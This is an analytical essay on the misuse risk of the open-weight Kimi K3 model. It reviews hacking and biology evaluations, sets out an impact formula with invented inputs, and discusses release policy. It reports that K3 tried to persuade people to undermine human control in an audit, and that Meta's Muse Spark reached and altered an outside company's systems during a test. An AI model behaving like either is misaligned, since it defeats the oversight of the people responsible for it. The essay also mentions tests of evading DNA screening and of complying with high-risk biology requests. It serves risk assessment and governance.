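K3 closed about 15% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models on ExploitBench, and about a third on the network attack. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models on public sale had already done so, and the two strongest succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

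K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. The 76.2% therefore shows how far K3 trails the US models, while the comparison with GLM-5.2 is a better guide to what K3's release gave criminals.

The institutes call the results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores draw on several kinds of task. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the US models are unnamed, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The samples were also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3%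 to 45%, and a model that gained full control in 7% of cases would have a 5% chance of scoring zero out of 41. The simulated network had no active defenders.

The institutes don't report retraining K3, so their scores are a lower bound on its worst-case capability. How far retraining could raise those scores depends on why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at programming. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, which would include little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If so, K3 lacks practice, which an attacker could provide through further training. Others suspect a deeper weakness. A security tester quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of the tester's own benchmarks, and another commenter thought open-weight models still had a long way to go in reasoning. Weak reasoning would be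 much harder for an attacker to fix.

The unfiltered build of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's further-trained successor, scored far higher on Moonshot's own attack-building tasks, so K3 clearly had room to improve. Few attackers could afford training on Moonshot's scale, but it would be a mistake to treat 32% as K3's limit.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches the same conclusion about K3's rank as the institutes. In Irregular's suite of long attacks, GLM-5.2 often finished scouting the target or completed an early stage of the break-in, but it solved no challenges. K3 kept track of attacks across several systems and recovered from repeated setbacks. On the harder FrontierCyber set, K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

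### Biology tests after the release

The joint evaluation covered only hacking. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in August on Moonshot's service and also ran the official weights on another company's servers with no filter. K3 scored 88.9% on 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 86.7% and OpenAI's much older GPT-4o scored 85.0%, so the test is too easy to show what K3 adds.

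More usefully, the audit found that the filter on Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1% of the harmless items from that test. According to thezvi, early users had reported finding no biology safeguards, so Moonshot may have added the filter after launch. The filter does not affect anyone who runs the weights elsewhere.

Reflection, the American company that makes Beam, compared K3 with 12 other open-weight models. The table shows K3's scores from the *Beam Model Technical Report* beside the best score from any of the others.

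| Test | Kimi K3 | Best of the others | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3% | 59.0% (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 33% |
| Advanced biology, written answers | 47.9% | 43.4% (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 14% |
| Virology laboratory know-how | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 60.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 77.0% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | Not given |

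K3 outscored the experts on every test that had an expert score, but GLM-5.2, which people could already download in July, scored slightly higher than K3 on the last three tests. On this evidence, K3 added little to the biological knowledge already available.

K3 may have added more on a test of practical computer work, in which models redesigned DNA sequences to evade screening software. It averaged 46.2%, the highest of the 13 models. The test had only ten sequences, and nobody ordered any DNA. Three AI models marked this test and the written answers. One was Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, but it had only one vote in three, so any favouritism probably had a limited effect. A repeat with different judges would still be worthwhile.

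Reflection gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have declined, and K3 refused at most 35.9% of them.

Reflection's planning trial with 20 novices also provides evidence about K3, the comparison model. Participants had five hours and could use only the model they were given. The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten K3 users scored zero, and one scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the K3 average would be 1.1.

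Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The zeros are fair evidence that K3 doesn't get a typical novice to a usable plan in an afternoon. But nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it can't measure uplift. The person who scored 56 also matters more to an assessor than the median. If one novice in 20 could get that far with K3, about ten in a group of 200 could.

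### A simple formula for expected impact

An assessor can combine the estimates in a product, added up over the groups who might misuse the model:

expected extra successes = sum over groups of (people with intent) × (share able to use the model) × (rise in yearly success probability over the baseline) × (years until an equal model would have appeared anyway)

Nobody has measured these inputs for K3, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people want to commit a certain serious crime, and 30% of them can run K3 or find a host that serves it. K3 raises each user's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points a year, and an equal model would have appeared six months later. Then

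200 × 0.3 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.06

Sixty people use the model, and K3 adds 0.12 expected successes a year, or 0.06 in six months. That is about a 6% chance of at least one extra success. If the rise is three times as large and the wait twice as long, the result is

200 × 0.3 × 0.006 × 1 = 0.36

and the chance of at least one extra success is about 30%.

Dividing people into groups matters because the people who can use a model best are often the ones it helps most. Suppose the 60 users consist of 10 skilled people, whose chance rises by 1 percentage point a year, and 50 novices, whose chance rises by 0.04 points. The average rise is still 0.2 points and the total is still 0.06, but the skilled people account for 0.05 of it. If the assessor has overestimated the novices' gain by a factor of two, the correct total is 0.055. The same error for the skilled people would make it 0.035.

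### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The ranges are also invented, but they are wider for inputs that are harder to measure.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Share able to use the model | 15% | 30% | 60% | 0.03 to 0.12 |
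| Rise in yearly success probability | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 2 points | 0.006 to 0.6 |
| Years until an equal model | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Multiplying all the low values together, or all the high ones, would exaggerate the range, since the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, the assessor can combine them on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 2 is 0.30 on that scale and a factor of 10 is 1, so the combined uncertainty is

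√(0.30² + 0.30² + 1² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.13, a factor of about 13

The estimate therefore ranges from about 0.004 to 0.8. Uncertainty about the rise in success probability accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. Knowing the other three inputs exactly would narrow the range only to 0.006–0.6, while knowing the rise to within a factor of 2 would narrow it to 0.015–0.24.

The rise in the success rate is also the hardest input to estimate. If people succeed 0.1% of the time without the model and 0.3% with it, a trial would need about 7,800 people per group to detect the difference reliably. At the Active Site laboratory trial's average cost per person, a trial that size would cost nearly $200 million. Active Site couldn't rule out that the models made no difference. A range made by multiplying and dividing an estimate by some factor can't include zero or a negative effect, so an assessor should separately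 state the chance that the model makes no difference.

The time until an equal model appears is easier to estimate, and for K3 it is now partly known. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, built complete attacks on ExploitBench. K3 had never done so, and its lead in hacking among open-weight models lasted less than two months. With a wait of 0.1 years, the central estimate falls from 0.06 to 0.012. An assessor working in July would have had to rely on past lags. In biology, K3 still had the highest score on some of Reflection's tests in November, so the same wait can't be used for both subjects.

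### Why withdrawing the download changes so little

If Moonshot had cancelled the release before 27 July, it would have prevented all 0.06 expected successes. If it instead removes the official download a month after release, users who already have copies keep them, and mirrors serve most newcomers. If the removal stops 5 of the 50 novices for the remaining five months, it prevents 5 × 0.0004 × 5/12, or about 0.0008 expected successes, which lowers the total from 0.06 to 0.059.

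Pressure on hosting companies would do more, because K3 is so large that most novices depend on a host. But even if all 50 novices lost access after a month, the total would fall only to about 0.052, because the ten skilled people could rent servers and load their own copies.

Withdrawal also can't shorten the time until an equal model appears or undo what people have already learned from K3. The estimated effect of withdrawal might be several times too low and still be small compared with the effect of not publishing.

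### Where the formula breaks down

**Rare catastrophes.** The formula estimates the number of successes but not their severity. Suppose 99% of successes kill ten people each and 1% kill a million. An estimate of 0.06 successes then means about 600 expected deaths, nearly all of them from an event with a chance of about 1 in 1,700. The most likely number of deaths is still zero. Reporting only the 600 would hide that, and reporting only the most likely outcome would be worse. A hundred releases that each carried a 1-in-1,700 chance would together have about a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

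Multiplying by the number of people assumes they work alone, but people also learn from one another. The ten skilled people expect 0.05 extra successes. Suppose any success leads to a published method that gives each of the 50 novices a 5% chance over the following year. That adds 0.05 × 50 × 0.05 = 0.125 expected successes, twice the original total, and the method remains available after better models appear. This effect is probably much larger in hacking, where people can copy a working program exactly, than in laboratory work, where they also have to learn manual skills.

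K3 also helps defenders, and better defences affect every attacker, including those who never use the model. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of success a year, and defenders using K3 fix enough flaws to cut that to 0.98%. Over six months, that prevents an expected 0.1 successes, more than the 0.06 that K3 added. Moonshot argues, according to The Indian Express, that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention. That may well be true, but defenders could already use GLM-5.2, so the assessor should count only what K3 lets them do beyond it. In biology, where countermeasures take years, the benefit within six months is probably close to zero.

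**A release can speed up the next one.** Other developers can study a published model, build on it or cite it as a precedent. If K3 leads to a model with four times its effect on success rates arriving three months early, that adds 200 × 0.3 × 0.008 × 0.25 = 0.12, twice K3's own total. The formula leaves this out and can even make the release look better, because an assessor who sees the next model arrive early may shorten the wait and lower the estimate. The correct wait is the one that would have occurred without the release, which nobody can observe.

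Reflection's report is a real example of a milder version. It rates Beam's contribution to biological risk as immaterial compared with the open-weight models already available, including K3. I don't think Reflection is wrong about Beam, which scored below K3 on several of these tests. But K3's release made Beam's easier to justify, and Beam's will make the next one easier to justify.

### What an assessor can report

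A single number such as 0.06 would make readers far too confident. Agarwal found that K3's behaviour changed several-fold between Moonshot's service and the separately hosted weights, and therefore recommends publishing the spread of results with the conditions that produced them. In one test of whether K3 would try to persuade people to undermine human control, it tried 7% of the time on Moonshot's service and 95% of the time on the separately hosted weights. The separately hosted weights had no filter, but Agarwal had also turned off K3's step-by-step reasoning there, so the audit can't show which change mattered.

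*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for the documents that accompany open weights. It asks who marked the answers, how many test items there were, the date of the test, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An impact assessment needs the same details and a few more. For K3, the main entries could look like this:

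| Entry | Kimi K3, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | GLM-5.2 without its safeguards; web search as a second baseline, to show the total change since people had no AI |
| Hacking ability | Above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading US models of July; 32% on ExploitBench is a floor |
| Biological ability | About level with GLM-5.2 on knowledge; possibly ahead on getting DNA orders past screening |
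| Expected impact | A range for each kind of harm, with the source of every input; on the invented inputs above, 0.004 to 0.8 extra successes |
| Tests not run | Further training by a simulated attacker; a trial that includes people without a model; attacks on a defended network |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if someone publishes a retrained K3 that is clearly better at hacking or biology |

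The list of missing tests matters because readers tend to take the absence of a result as reassurance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* names three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model, and trials with people. Almost all the public evidence on K3 comes from automated tests. Outsiders who try to add to it can run into obstacles. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after the audit, which used OpenAI's models as judges and for comparison, sent biology questions through them. The institutes may fill some of the gaps, since UK AISI said in July that it intended to give K3 the same hacking tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

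A fixed review date keeps readers from mistaking an old estimate for a current one. K3's hacking estimate needed revising within two months, when GLM-5.3 came out.

### The scope of the US review

Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review, according to thezvi. It may not have been expected to. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that little is known about the programme but that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

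The review may also be limited to hacking risks. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reports that the executive order tells officials to assess models' advanced hacking abilities and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model dangerous mainly in biology could fall below that level even if the review included open weights. CAISI has separate agreements with the major AI companies that cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

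MacCarthy wants reviews to include open-weight models. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same checks. Users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, so reviewing only the version with safeguards would not test what people will be able to use. This is the usual objection to reviewing such models at all, but a review could meet it by removing the safeguards first.

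Acting on a bad result is harder. MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail, and argues that a US ban would reach Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. In the invented example, the ban would mostly stop the novices. It couldn't make Moonshot hold back its weights, and MacCarthy accepts that the US would need China's cooperation. China may have its own reasons to act. In October it proposed rules that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that help find software flaws, The Indian Express reported. If the final rules covered the weights of general-purpose models, they would bind Moonshot, which an American review can't do.
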